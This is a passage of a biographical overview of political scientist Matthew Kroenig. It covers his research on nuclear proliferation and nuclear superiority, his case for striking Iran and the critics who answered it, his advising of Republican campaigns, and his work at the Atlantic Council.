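# Matthew Kroenig: career, books and writing on nuclear strategy and technology

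## Education, early Pentagon work and research on the spread of nuclear weapons, to 2010

Matthew Kroenig, born in 1977, is an American political scientist who studies nuclear weapons and competition among great powers. He is a professor at Georgetown University in Washington and a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council (*Matthew Kroenig*), a foreign policy institute, and he has worked in the Department of Defense and the intelligence community across the Bush, Obama and Trump administrations. He is best known for arguing that an advantage in nuclear forces helps a state in a crisis and that the United States should be willing to strike Iran's nuclear facilities, two positions that many nuclear scholars reject. In earlier research, he studied the narrower question of why a state with nuclear technology would give it to a state without it.

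Most writing on nuclear weapons starts from deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack could benefit it. The threat has to be believable, and the means of carrying it out have to survive the attack. If one state could destroy all of its rival's missiles in a first strike, the rival could not credibly threaten to retaliate, and in a crisis it would have a reason to fire its missiles before it lost them. A second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force, removes that problem. It usually relies on submarines or mobile launchers that an attacker cannot find. Strategists speak of strategic stability when no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

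Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, to more states. The means matter because the hardest part of building a bomb is usually obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. Scholars disagree about how much harm proliferation does. Pessimists expect each new arsenal to raise the chance of nuclear war, while optimists expect deterrence to restrain new nuclear states much as it restrained the United States and the Soviet Union.

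### From Missouri to Georgetown

Kroenig grew up outside St. Louis and earned a history degree from the University of Missouri in 2000. He became interested in world affairs late, and traced that interest to a summer on Semester at Sea in "The Jet Set Life of Professor Kroenig," a 2015 profile in Georgetown's student newspaper, *The Hoya*. The study voyage took him to nine countries in three months and made him want to be a diplomat. He instead went to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, where he chose nuclear proliferation as his subject a few weeks before the September 11, 2001, attacks. He received his MA in 2003 and PhD in political science in 2007.

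In October 2006, Kroenig presented his dissertation, "The Enemy of My Enemy Is My Customer", at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where he was a predoctoral fellow (CISAC seminar notice, *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Customer*, 2006). He also held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center.

Sources differ on when Kroenig moved to Georgetown. The Hoya reports that he joined as an assistant professor after his doctorate in 2007, while the university's Global Database gives 2008. He may have accepted the job in 2007 and started a year later, after his year at Harvard. He gained tenure in 2013. The Wisconsin public broadcaster WPR (*Matthew Kroenig*) still introduced him as an associate professor when his 2020 book was forthcoming, so he probably became a full professor around 2020.

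### Deterring a group without territory

Kroenig first worked for the government while he was a graduate student. The Atlantic Council dates this work to 2004–2005 and does not distinguish his time at the Pentagon from his time at the intelligence agencies. Eric Schmitt and Thom Shanker, the New York Times reporters who wrote *Counterstrike* (2011), a history of the American campaign against al-Qaeda, give a fuller account. In *Remarks on Counterstrike*, Schmitt (2012) said that Kroenig was a CIA intern in the summer of 2005 and spent the second half of the summer on loan to the Pentagon's policy office. Two later biographies, *Dr. Matthew Kroenig* and his author note at Fair Observer, list the CIA's Strategic Assessments Group as a former employer. Neither dates that job or connects it to the internship, though the internship is the obvious candidate.

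At the Pentagon, Kroenig worked with Barry Pavel, an analyst who had spent years on Cold War deterrence. They asked whether any of that thinking could apply to al-Qaeda. The official position at the time, set out in President Bush's 2002 National Security Strategy, was that traditional deterrence would not work against terrorists. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, quotes a 2002 RAND report that described deterrence as "too limiting and too naïve" for the purpose.

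Schmitt and Shanker (2012) set out good reasons for the doubt in *Terrorism, Counterterrorism and 'The New Darwinism' of American National Security Policy*. Al-Qaeda had nothing comparable to the cities, factories and missile silos that the Soviet Union did not want to lose. A ballistic missile reveals who fired it, but a bomb smuggled into a port may not reveal who sent it. It is also hard to find a threat that would deter someone who already intends to die.

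Pavel and Kroenig replied that terrorists value many things besides territory. They drew up a list of twelve, based partly on interviews with prisoners, which Keck (2011) reproduces in a review of *Counterstrike*. It includes personal glory, reputation, support among Muslim populations, trust in fellow cell members, the well-being of one's family and the chance that an attack will succeed. The United States could put some of these at risk. It could also make success less likely, so that an attack seemed a waste of a life and scarce resources. A second list in their slides broke a terrorist network into nine functions, including leadership, safe havens, weapons and finances. This list mattered because the people who perform those functions differ. A financier who moves money for a fee can lose a business, a house and a comfortable life, and may drop the client to keep them, even if nothing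 would deter the leaders.

Schmitt's example of the financier's case comes from Nangarhar province in eastern Afghanistan, where the Taliban moved money through about 300 family-run exchange businesses called hawalas. American and Afghan forces shut six of them and threatened to close the others if they kept serving the Taliban. By Schmitt's account the others complied, and Taliban operations in the province suffered. This is deterrence in the ordinary sense, because a threat changed someone's choice. In his Iraqi example, American and Iraqi forces killed or captured the clerics who blessed suicide bombers before their missions, after which some recruits lost their nerve and went home. That fits the ordinary sense only in part, since the recruits may have changed their minds but the clerics were removed by force. Schmitt gives no attack figures for either case, and commanders may have thought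 of putting pressure on the hawalas without a Pentagon briefing.

Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defense, took the summer's briefing to Bush in 2005, at the president's Texas ranch according to Schmitt and at Camp David according to Keck. Bush was sceptical. General James Cartwright, who commanded the US nuclear arsenal, helped make the case by pointing out that limited missile defence rested on a similar idea, since an enemy that expects its missiles to fail may not launch them. By 2006 the administration's counterterrorism strategy included the phrase "new deterrence calculus", and the 2011 National Military Strategy, under Obama, committed the United States to holding accountable any government complicit in an attack. That commitment partly makes up for terrorists' lack of a return address, because a state that shelters or supplies them has territory to lose.

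Schmitt and Shanker themselves ask whether the administration had found a new strategy or just a new slogan. The question is fair, because calling the policy "new deterrence" stretched the word to include better defences and the disruption of networks, which reduce an enemy's ability to attack whether or not the enemy reconsiders. Keck similarly argues that the comparison with Cold War deterrence is strained, because overwhelming retaliation was central to it and is absent here.

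Sources also differ on how much credit they give Kroenig for the strategy. The Carnegie Council (*Matthew Kroenig*) names him as its author and calls him a "strategist" in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, while Georgetown University's profile, *Matthew Kroenig*, calls him "a principal author". Schmitt and Shanker describe an intern working jointly with a senior analyst and other colleagues, and their account is the one based on interviews with the officials involved. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave Kroenig its Award for Outstanding Achievement for the work.

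### Why one state would help another build the bomb

Kroenig turned the dissertation into an article in the *American Political Science Review* in February 2009 and then a book, *Exporting the Bomb* (Cornell University Press, 2010), which received an honourable mention for the International Studies Association's best book award. Scholars had written a great deal about why states want nuclear weapons and much less about why other states supply them. Kroenig studied sensitive nuclear assistance, which he defined as help from one state that directly advances another's ability to build nuclear weapons. He counted three kinds: help with designing and building a weapon, transfers of weapons-grade material, and help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He excluded ordinary civilian cooperation, such as the sale of a power reactor.

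In *Exporting the Bomb*, a talk adapted for the Cato Institute, Kroenig (2010) called the usual explanation, money, "essentially incorrect" and offered a strategic one. It starts by defining a state as powerful relative to another if it could invade that state with ground troops. By this definition, the United States is powerful relative to almost every country, while a regional power is powerful only relative to its neighbours.

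When a country acquires nuclear weapons, a state that could previously have invaded it must reckon with nuclear retaliation. Few will believe the stronger state's threats to use force. It may be pulled into crises in the region because it has the means to intervene there, and it must divert diplomats and intelligence officers to watching the new arsenal. Its allies will depend less on its protection if they get nuclear weapons of their own. A state that could never have invaded has none of these advantages to lose, and it may even gain if the new arsenal constrains a stronger rival.

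Kroenig derived three predictions from this. The more powerful a state is relative to a possible recipient, the less likely it is to help, because it would be constraining itself. A state is more likely to help a recipient with which it shares an enemy, because doing so constrains the enemy. And a state that depends on a superpower for its security is less likely to help anyone, because proliferation anywhere harms superpowers, and they will punish clients that contribute to it. In *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* (2009), Kroenig applied the same reasoning to the debate between proliferation optimists and pessimists, arguing that proliferation is bad for states that can project power over the new nuclear state and sometimes good for those that cannot.

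To test the predictions, Kroenig built a dataset covering 1951 to 2000. The possible suppliers were the nuclear-armed states and those that had mastered parts of the fuel cycle, and the possible recipients were all the non-nuclear states, according to *Understanding Why Nuclear States Provide Sensitive Nuclear Assistance* from IGERT, the graduate training programme that supported the dissertation. In almost every pairing, in almost every year, no sensitive transfer took place. Such rare outcomes are difficult to analyse statistically, and Kroenig's article cites work by Gary King and Langche Zeng on logistic regression for rare events. This method estimates how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome and corrects for the bias that arises when the outcome hardly ever occurs.

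The results matched the theory's predictions. In the journal article *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) found that the supplier's strategic position was the most important determinant of assistance. He found no support for economic explanations. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) noted that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to provide assistance. But there were so few transfers among so many pairings that a few debatable codings could affect the results considerably, so the argument depends heavily on the case histories.

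The longest of these is French help to Israel from 1959 to 1965, and Israel is thought to have had a weapon by 1967. France and Israel shared an enemy in Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt, which led the Arab coalition against Israel and aided the rebels France was fighting in Algeria. France was also hard for Washington to pressure. The United States refused Israel's requests and tried to stop the French. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* of Kroenig's work cites a 1963 American intelligence estimate which warned that a regional clash could accidentally escalate into one between the superpowers. France did not share this worry. The comparison is a good one because the recipient is the same and the supplier differs.

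The French case fits the first prediction less well. France had landed troops in Egypt, next door to Israel, during the Suez crisis of 1956, so classing it as a state unable to intervene there is a judgement call. The Algerian war ended in 1962, three years before the assistance did, which leaves the wider rivalry with Nasser as the explanation for the later years.

The Soviet Union's help to China, which the Belfer Center's summary of *Exporting the Bomb* dates to 1958–1960, is even harder to explain with Kroenig's theory, because Moscow could have sent an army into China and helped anyway. Kroenig argues that hostility to the United States outweighed the danger at first, and that Soviet leaders reversed themselves as they came to see a Chinese bomb as a threat. The reversal fits the theory well, but the initial decision fits only if a common enemy can override relative power, and the theory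 gives no way to predict when it will.

George Michael raised the main objection to *Exporting the Bomb* in his *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review, where he praised the research but thought the book gave "short shrift" to economic incentives. He thought North Korea's help to Syria looked like a sale, and he saw commercial motives in Russia's nuclear work in Iran. His best example is the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Michael argued that money held the network together, whatever Pakistan's generals hoped for, and that its parts came from private firms in several countries whose governments may not have been making any strategic choice. In September 2010, Carnegie brought Kroenig together with David Albright, whose book *Peddling Peril* examined that illicit trade, to discuss what drives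 nuclear supply (Carnegie 2010).

Kroenig had partly answered this. He held that Khan acted with the support of the Pakistani government, which was estranged from Washington before 2001 and hoped to burden it with new nuclear adversaries. He also accepted that states sometimes sell for profit, but argued that they do not do so when the sale would undermine their own security. This brings the two accounts closer together. Under the strategic theory, North Korea was free to sell to Syria because it could not invade the country and had no superpower patron to offend. Its need for hard currency explains why it wanted to. The theory is better at explaining which states will refrain than why others go ahead. It explains little about private smuggling, since Kroenig defined his subject as state-sponsored transfers.

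In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, Gheorghe (2019) also focused on supply but emphasised a different mechanism, competition among suppliers, with the United States and the Soviet Union acting to thwart it. Kroenig had shown in a companion article, *Importing the Bomb* (2009), that states that receive sensitive assistance are more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

Kroenig applied this research to policy in the Cato talk of August 2010, by which time he had begun a year at the Pentagon working on Iran. American officials kept expecting Russia and China to come to support the American position on Iran's nuclear programme. Kroenig thought they would not, because a nuclear-armed Iran would constrain the United States far more than Russia or China. He concluded that Washington would have to either live with an Iranian bomb or stop the programme without their help.

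## The case for striking Iran and the theory of nuclear superiority, 2010–2018

From July 2010 to July 2011, Kroenig was a special adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, responsible for strategy and policy on Iran. He held the post on a fellowship from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. Within six months of leaving, he published "Time to Attack Iran" (2012) in the Council's magazine, *Foreign Affairs*, arguing that the United States should bomb Iran's nuclear facilities. The article brought him wide attention, and he developed its argument in a book, *A Time to Attack* (2014). Over the same years, he also studied whether having more nuclear weapons than a rival helps a state win a crisis. Both projects depend on how far a small arsenal can constrain a state with a large one.

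### The case for a limited strike

Kroenig's case for a strike built on his earlier research into which states are constrained when another country acquires nuclear weapons. He argued that a nuclear-armed Iran could threaten nuclear war in response to any American initiative in the region, and that Saudi Arabia would probably want a bomb of its own. He feared a crisis between Iran and Israel that neither side could control, though he did not expect Iran to start a suicidal war on purpose. The two countries, he argued, lacked secure second-strike forces, clear lines of communication and the long missile flight times that had given Washington and Moscow a chance to think.

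Kroenig thought containment, the alternative to a strike, would require more than its supporters admitted. The United States would have to keep large forces in the region for decades and promise to defend its partners there, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In *Five reasons to attack Iran*, he doubted that anyone would believe the promise and asked whether America would really "trade New York for Riyadh".

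He also thought time was short. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran could produce a weapon within six months of deciding to. Kroenig wrote that the United States would have to strike at once or lose its last opportunity if Iran expelled inspectors, enriched uranium to the 90 per cent needed for weapons or installed advanced centrifuges at its plant near Qom.

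The targets would include the uranium-conversion plant at Isfahan, the heavy-water reactor at Arak and the workshops that made centrifuges, all above ground. The enrichment plant at Natanz lay under reinforced concrete, but Kroenig expected the 30,000-pound Massive Ordnance Penetrator, a bomb that can go through up to 200 feet of concrete, to destroy it. The Qom plant was inside a mountain but did not yet hold much equipment, so he thought that if the United States acted quickly, it could leave the plant alone.

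Iran's retaliation was the harder problem. Kroenig proposed that the United States first make clear that it wanted to destroy the nuclear programme, not overthrow the government. It would then name the acts that would bring a devastating response, such as an attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which roughly a fifth of the world's oil passes, or sustained attacks on Gulf states and American forces. It would absorb anything less, including several days of missile salvos at its bases, and persuade Israel to stay out, as Israel had in the 1991 Gulf War. Kroenig expected Iran's leaders to accept these limits because crossing them would put their own survival at risk. Iraq and Syria had not gone to war after Israel bombed their reactors in 1981 and 2007. He estimated that a strike would probably delay Iran's programme by anywhere from a few years to a decade, and perhaps end it permanently.

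Colin Kahl, who had overseen Middle East policy at the Pentagon during Kroenig's year there, answered him in the next issue. In *Not Time to Attack Iran*, Kahl (2012) objected that six months was the time Iran needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium. He wrote that a device Iran could test would take at least a year and a deliverable weapon considerably longer, and that no hard evidence showed that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had decided to build one. Kroenig later replied in *Still Time to Attack Iran*, written while negotiators were discussing a comprehensive nuclear deal. He now estimated that Iran could reach a weapons capability in two or three months. He argued that once Iran had bomb-grade material it could hide it, and bombing the plants would no longer help, however long the warhead took. This is a good answer to Kahl's objection about the deadline, but it doesn't address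 his other point, that inspectors would notice enrichment to weapons grade at the declared plants while there was still time to act.

Kroenig and Kahl disagreed about what Iranian leaders would believe if the United States attacked, and so about the risk of escalation. Kahl argued that Iran's leaders had staked their legitimacy on resisting pressure over the nuclear programme, so they would see an attack on it as an attack on the regime, whatever Washington told them. Both sides would also expect the oil market to force an early end to the fighting, which gave Iran a reason to hit hard at the start. Kahl also argued that the effects of a successful strike would not last. Saddam Hussein had secretly restarted his weapons programme after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and bombs would not remove what Iranian engineers knew. The United States would have to keep forces in the Gulf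 ready to attack again, so it would still need to contain Iran after a strike.

Other critics thought Kroenig had treated the two options unevenly. Bill Keller, a *New York Times* columnist, wrote that he had combined "the alarmist worst case" about the Iranian threat with the most optimistic view of what America could do about it, and that his former Pentagon colleagues were "pretty appalled". Stephen Walt, a Harvard political scientist, made a similar complaint in *Foreign Policy*. *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran*, another reply to the article, first objects that Kroenig expects Iran's leaders to take great risks once they have a bomb but to become careful after an American air raid. Kroenig could reply that leaders may well be bolder when they feel protected than when they feel exposed. But this defence works only if the raid leaves them confident that they will survive, which Kahl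 doubted.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

In June 2025 the United States bombed Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, the mountain plant near Qom. Kroenig had thought a quick strike could skip Fordow, but by 2025 it was the hardest target in the country. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed within days. This was very close to the token retaliation Kroenig had predicted, and the all-out response that Kahl feared did not come. However, Israel, which was meant to stay out of the fighting under the 2012 plan, had started the campaign and spent more than a week destroying Iranian air defences and missile launchers, so Iran may have had less to fire.

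The United States and Israel began the second war together in February 2026. The opening strikes killed Khamenei and dozens of senior officials, but the regime stayed in control and began to retaliate almost immediately, according to Brookings' *Blowback* (2026). Killing the supreme leader on the first day removed the reassurance on which Kroenig's plan depended, so the war did not test a limited strike. Its course does broadly fit his claim that Iran would save its worst retaliation for a threat to its existence. American forces stationed in the Middle East no longer have sanctuary from attack, according to Brookings' *The end of the American way of war?* (2026), which is far more serious than a few salvos that soon taper off. In *The Limitations of Hard Power in Iran*, Froman (2026) similarly distinguished operations of limited ambition from an attempt to reshape a whole region from a distance.

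Kahl's predictions have held up better over the longer term. The June 2025 strikes may have set the nuclear programme back by years, but they did not keep the United States out of another war eight months later. According to War on the Rocks' *Strike, Counterstrike, Repeat* (2026), an April truce had effectively collapsed by June, and Iran was refusing to separate its talks with Washington from Israel's fight with Hezbollah in Lebanon. Kahl had named Hezbollah as a likely way for the fighting to spread. He had also written that America would win only "in the narrow operational sense". The legal scholar Michael Schmitt reached much the same judgement that November in *The Iran War* (2026), writing that the United States had prevailed in nearly every engagement but was losing the war. Kroenig had suggested that an attack might eventually give Iranian dissidents an opening, but so far power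 has passed to Khamenei's son Mojtaba (Bucy, *Tehran is a Different Beast Now*, 2026).

### Why a larger arsenal might help

Kroenig's theory of nuclear superiority starts from a problem most scholars accept. When two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war, because the war would destroy it too. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was brinkmanship, in which a state threatens to raise the risk that a crisis slips out of control. Each side raises this shared risk until one gives way. The winner is the side with more resolve, meaning the one willing to run the greater risk of war.

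Scholars in this tradition, notably Robert Jervis, concluded that extra warheads are useless once both sides can destroy each other, because the outcome of a crisis then depends on resolve, and resolve depends on how much each side cares about the issue. Kroenig agreed that resolve decides such crises, but he argued that it also depends on how much each side would lose in a war. In his account, a state with a larger arsenal can destroy more of its rival's weapons before they are launched, and usually faces fewer of them to begin with. It therefore expects to lose less and can hold out longer.

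A calculation with invented numbers and a simpler model than Kroenig's shows how nuclear superiority can help a state win a crisis. Suppose winning would leave a state V better off than conceding, and nuclear war would leave it L worse off than conceding. If standing firm carries a probability p of war, it is worthwhile when (1 − p)V is greater than pL, or when p is below V/(V + L). Let both states value winning at 10. The superior state would lose 90 in a war, so its limit is 10/100, or 10 per cent. The inferior state would lose 190, so its limit is 10/200, or 5 per cent, and it gives way first. But if the inferior state valued winning at 40, its limit would rise to about 17 per cent and it would prevail. In this model, superiority helps when the stakes are similar, but a large enough difference in stakes outweighs it.

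### Twenty crises and two hundred threats

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) tested the theory with the International Crisis Behavior dataset. He examined all 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, from the Korean War to the standoff after the 2001 attack on India's parliament. Some involved more than two nuclear powers, so recording each state's result against each opponent gave him 52 observations. He counted a state as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent. Superior states achieved their basic goals 53 per cent of the time, and inferior states 15 per cent. Kroenig later wrote that he had expected to find no effect.

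The same issue of *International Organization* carried a study that seemed to show the opposite. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats, which are demands, backed by the threat of force, that an opponent change the status quo. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states more than 30 per cent. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that the consequences of using them to gain something a state has long lived without would outweigh the gain.

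Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly tested whether having nuclear weapons helps a state change the status quo, while Kroenig tested whether having more of them helps a state get what it wants, which may be to preserve the status quo. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for instance, the United States sent ships and China did not attack Taiwan. Kroenig counted this as an American victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann saw it as at most successful deterrence, which is not evidence about compellence (forcing a change). Kroenig replied that the line between the two is often unclear. Whether the Cuban missile crisis was deterrence or compellence depends on whether the status quo is the situation before or after the Soviet missiles arrived.

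In March 2013 Kroenig debated Sechser and Fuhrmann in a four-part series on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Kroenig (2013) criticised Sechser's dataset of threats because almost nothing in it predicted success. In some of the supplementary results, weaker states did better than strong ones. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, replied that theories of bargaining predict this, and that scholars should judge data by how they were collected, not by whether they like the results. But this defence creates a problem for their own conclusion, as another post on the blog suggested. If strong states fail as often as weak ones because they demand more, nuclear states may also demand more, and a low success rate would not show that their weapons are useless.

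Sechser and Fuhrmann argued less convincingly that Kroenig's result was a coin flip, because the superior side had won only 10 of his 20 crises. In their own table, the inferior side won two and the other eight had no winner. Kroenig made the same point with his percentages in his final reply, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013).

The ten-to-two split still rests on only twelve decided crises. If each were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time, just inside the 5 per cent threshold that social scientists usually apply. Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected to the Congo crisis of 1964, in which American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to rescue hostages from Soviet-backed rebels. Washington made no demand of Moscow and won no concession from it. Without the Congo and Taiwan,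 both debatable cases, the split is eight to two, which still favours Kroenig but misses the threshold, since chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 11 per cent of the time.

Kroenig's 52 observations do not really solve this problem. Sechser and Fuhrmann compared them to an exit poll that lists each voter twice, once for one candidate and once against the other. Kroenig answered that recording each participant separately is standard practice, because both states in a crisis can succeed or both can fail. He added that the result was similar when he counted whole crises, since at least one superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of them and at least one inferior state did in 20 per cent.

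Alliances matter more to the statistics. In the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961, the Soviet Union prevailed over the United States, Britain and France, although the United States had far more warheads. Kroenig compared arsenals pair by pair, so the Soviet Union counted as superior to Britain and to France, and the crisis produced four observations in favour of his theory even though the stronger side lost. When Sechser and Fuhrmann credited each state with its allies' weapons, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig thought this unreasonable because in the Suez crisis of 1956 the United States itself pressed Britain and France to withdraw, so the three were hardly acting together. He reported that his result held when he removed states with a nuclear-armed protector. Each side had chosen a crisis that suited its argument, and the right treatment of alliances probably varies from one crisis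 to the next, which a single coding rule cannot capture.

Later work has been less favourable to Kroenig. In *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, Logan (2022) addressed the conflicting statistical results and questioned whether total warheads measure usable power. *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority Brinkmanship Theory* gives the example of a year in which the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads but had loaded barely half of them on delivery vehicles. Using revised measures, Logan found that superiority was not a significant factor in crisis outcomes.

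### The 2018 book and its critics

*The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018) turned the article into a defence of American policy. The United States has kept thousands of warheads, although a few dozen on submarines would give it a second-strike capability. Jervis had called this illogical, but Kroenig argued that policymakers had understood something academics had missed. The United States protects more than 30 allies, any of whom could draw it into a contest with a nuclear power, so extra resolve is especially valuable to it. He also argued that American superiority strengthens strategic stability. Commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces this claim to his belief that no rival would dare challenge a superior United States.

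The book added estimates of how much damage the United States would suffer in nuclear wars with different opponents, a test on compellent threats, and four case studies: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. For Cuba, Kroenig quoted a memo in which General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted America's "strategic advantage" and concluded that "this is no time to run scared".

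Three scholars reviewed the book in an online forum, Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (2019). Charles Glaser, a leading theorist of mutual assured destruction, accepted Kroenig's logic where one side can do only limited damage, as with North Korea, but said that strategists had long known it. He rejected it for two states that can each destroy the other. A modern economy might collapse after dozens or hundreds of nuclear explosions, so further warheads would add little damage. In the numerical example above, both states would then lose about 190 and have the same limits, and only their stakes would differ.

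Kroenig replied that millions of people would survive even a very large attack, and that officials have a duty to care how many. He also pointed out that American leaders kept worrying about the nuclear balance in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. Their worry shows that they thought the balance mattered, but not that it changed the outcome of any crisis. Rachel Whitlark, another reviewer, wanted evidence that American leaders took risks over Cuba that they would not have taken without nuclear superiority. Taylor's memo comes close, but it records one general's advice, not the president's reasons.

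The historical record may not be enough to settle Kroenig's argument with Glaser. Glaser thought nuclear weapons were irrelevant to five of the American-Soviet crises in the dataset, including those over the Congo and Angola. Kroenig answered that a weaker state may back down early because it fears escalation, so leaving out the mild crises would hide the effect of nuclear superiority. Even without Glaser's five, the side with nuclear superiority is ahead by eight to one. Glaser's more serious objection was that the gravest superpower crises came before mutual assured destruction was firmly in place, which leaves very little evidence from the conditions where the two theories disagree.

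Negeen Pegahi, the third reviewer, focused on measurement and Kargil. She imagined a country of one billion people that expects to lose 34 million in a war, and a country of 100 million that expects to lose 33 million. Kroenig compares total deaths, so he would call the second country superior, although it would lose a third of its people. At Kargil, Pakistan started the conflict despite having the weaker arsenal, and India, with the stronger one, forbade its forces to cross the line dividing Kashmir. Kroenig replied that his theory is probabilistic, and that India was cautious but still escalated further than Pakistan and achieved its aims. That is true, but a single case does little to confirm a theory that can accommodate both boldness and restraint by the superior state. India's success also fits the argument of *Threading the Needle* (2025) that a nuclear power can sometimes coerce another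 by threatening a limited conventional victory, and that superiority has only a restricted role.

The theory is also in some tension with the case for attacking Iran. If superiority gives a state the edge in a crisis, the United States should have a very large edge over an Iran with a handful of bombs, and containment should be more workable than Kroenig allowed in 2012. He could reply that the first few warheads matter most because they raise America's expected loss from almost nothing to something terrible, so Washington might still win most confrontations with Tehran but would enter fewer of them. Sechser and Fuhrmann, by contrast, concluded from their data that fears of Iranian nuclear blackmail were at least somewhat overblown. The recent wars point to a limit on America's own leverage, since its arsenal did not make a non-nuclear Iran capitulate in either, as Inkstick's *Why Didn't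 US Nukes Force Iran to Capitulate* (2026) observes.

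## Republican campaigns, the Atlantic Council and rivalry with China, 2012–2026

While Kroenig was making the case for striking Iran, he also advised Republican politicians. He advised Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign on foreign policy. For the 2016 election he first joined Scott Walker, the governor of Wisconsin, as a senior national security adviser, and after Walker dropped out he moved to the campaign of Marco Rubio, then a senator from Florida. Over the next decade his writing expanded from nuclear weapons to the whole contest between the United States and its main rivals, above all China.

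### The "Never Trump" letter and the Trump administration

Kroenig was one of more than 100 Republican foreign policy specialists who signed an open letter against Donald Trump in March 2016. According to *Never Trump* (2020), Robert Saldin and Steven Teles's history of the Republican professionals who opposed Trump, Kroenig saw the letter as part of campaigning for Rubio and came to regret signing it once Trump was president. The timing fits, since Rubio didn't leave the race until about two weeks later. But the letter went further than a primary campaign needed to, because its signatories promised to work against Trump's election as well as his nomination.

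A few months into the new administration, Kroenig argued in "The Case for Trump's Foreign Policy" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2017) that Trump had appointed capable people and taken sensible positions, such as pressing allies to spend more on defence. The argument about people soon looked weaker, because Rex Tillerson, H. R. McMaster and James Mattis, who ran the State Department, the National Security Council and the Pentagon that spring, had all left or resigned by the end of 2018. The argument about positions lasted better, as the Biden administration kept much of Trump's harder line on China.

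Kroenig also worked for the government during these years, though his role is unclear. The Atlantic Council's current biography dates his service in the Department of Defense and the intelligence community under Trump to 2017–2021, without giving a job title. Older versions list three Pentagon offices: Strategy, Middle East, and Nuclear and Missile Defense. The first two match his work in 2005 and 2010–11, so he probably served in the third under Trump. His role was almost certainly part-time or advisory, because he was teaching at Georgetown and joined the Council's staff in 2018. That may also explain how he could serve despite having signed the letter. The Trump White House was reluctant to give signatories political appointments, but an outside adviser does not need one.

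### Running the Scowcroft Center

The Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security is the Atlantic Council's programme on defence and grand strategy. Kroenig joined it as a nonresident senior fellow in 2013 and became its deputy director in 2018, according to the Atlantic Council (2023), which announced his promotion to senior director in February 2023. He had already been running the Center as acting director. He succeeded Barry Pavel, an analyst he had worked with on deterring al-Qaeda in 2005, who left for the RAND Corporation in 2022. By September 2023 Kroenig was also a Council vice president.

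Kroenig managed more than forty resident staff, who worked on strategy, the Indo-Pacific, transatlantic security, military technology and national resilience. The center also housed the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. He also oversaw the Atlantic Council's network of nearly 700 nonresident experts. Much of the work was administrative. The post requires someone who can oversee dozens of projects and more than 100 donors at once, according to the Council's job description.

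### Do democracies win great-power rivalries?

*The Return of Great Power Rivalry* (2020) is Kroenig's most ambitious book in historical scope. He treats the United States as a status quo power, which wants to preserve the existing international order, and China and Russia as revisionist powers, which want to change it. He argues that democracies usually prevail over autocratic rivals in the long run because they tend to build more wealth, attract better allies and fight more effectively. Many commentators at the time thought instead that China's government had the advantage because it could plan for decades and act without waiting for a legislature.

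The economic part of the argument is that people invest more, and lend to the state at lower interest, when a ruler needs a legislature's consent to take property, because the ruler's promise to leave it alone is believable. If a ruler can seize property at will, people have a reason to hide it or send it abroad. Eighteenth-century Britain is the standard example. Although France had more than twice its population, Britain could borrow at lower interest and fight long wars on credit. Lenders expected Britain to repay them because Parliament controlled taxes and many of the government's creditors sat in Parliament or had influence there. The French monarchy defaulted on part of its debt in 1770, and a fiscal crisis in the late 1780s helped bring it down.

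Alliances work in a similar way. A treaty that a legislature has debated and ratified is hard to abandon quietly. Allies can also see how an open government makes its decisions and lobby to change them, so they have less reason to fear its power and band together against it. China, by contrast, has one formal treaty ally, North Korea.

Elected leaders risk losing office if they lose a war, so they should choose their wars more carefully than autocrats do. Autocrats must also keep part of their strength at home to guard against coups and uprisings. Kroenig accepted that autocrats can move faster and more boldly, but he thought the same lack of restraint produces their worst blunders.

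He tested this with statistics and seven historical chapters. Using data on states since 1816, he reported that democracies were more likely than autocracies to become major powers and to reach the top of the international system. The chapters cover Athens against Persia and Sparta, the Roman Republic against Carthage and Macedon, Venice against Byzantium and Milan, the Dutch Republic against Spain, Britain against France, Britain against Germany, and the United States against the Soviet Union.

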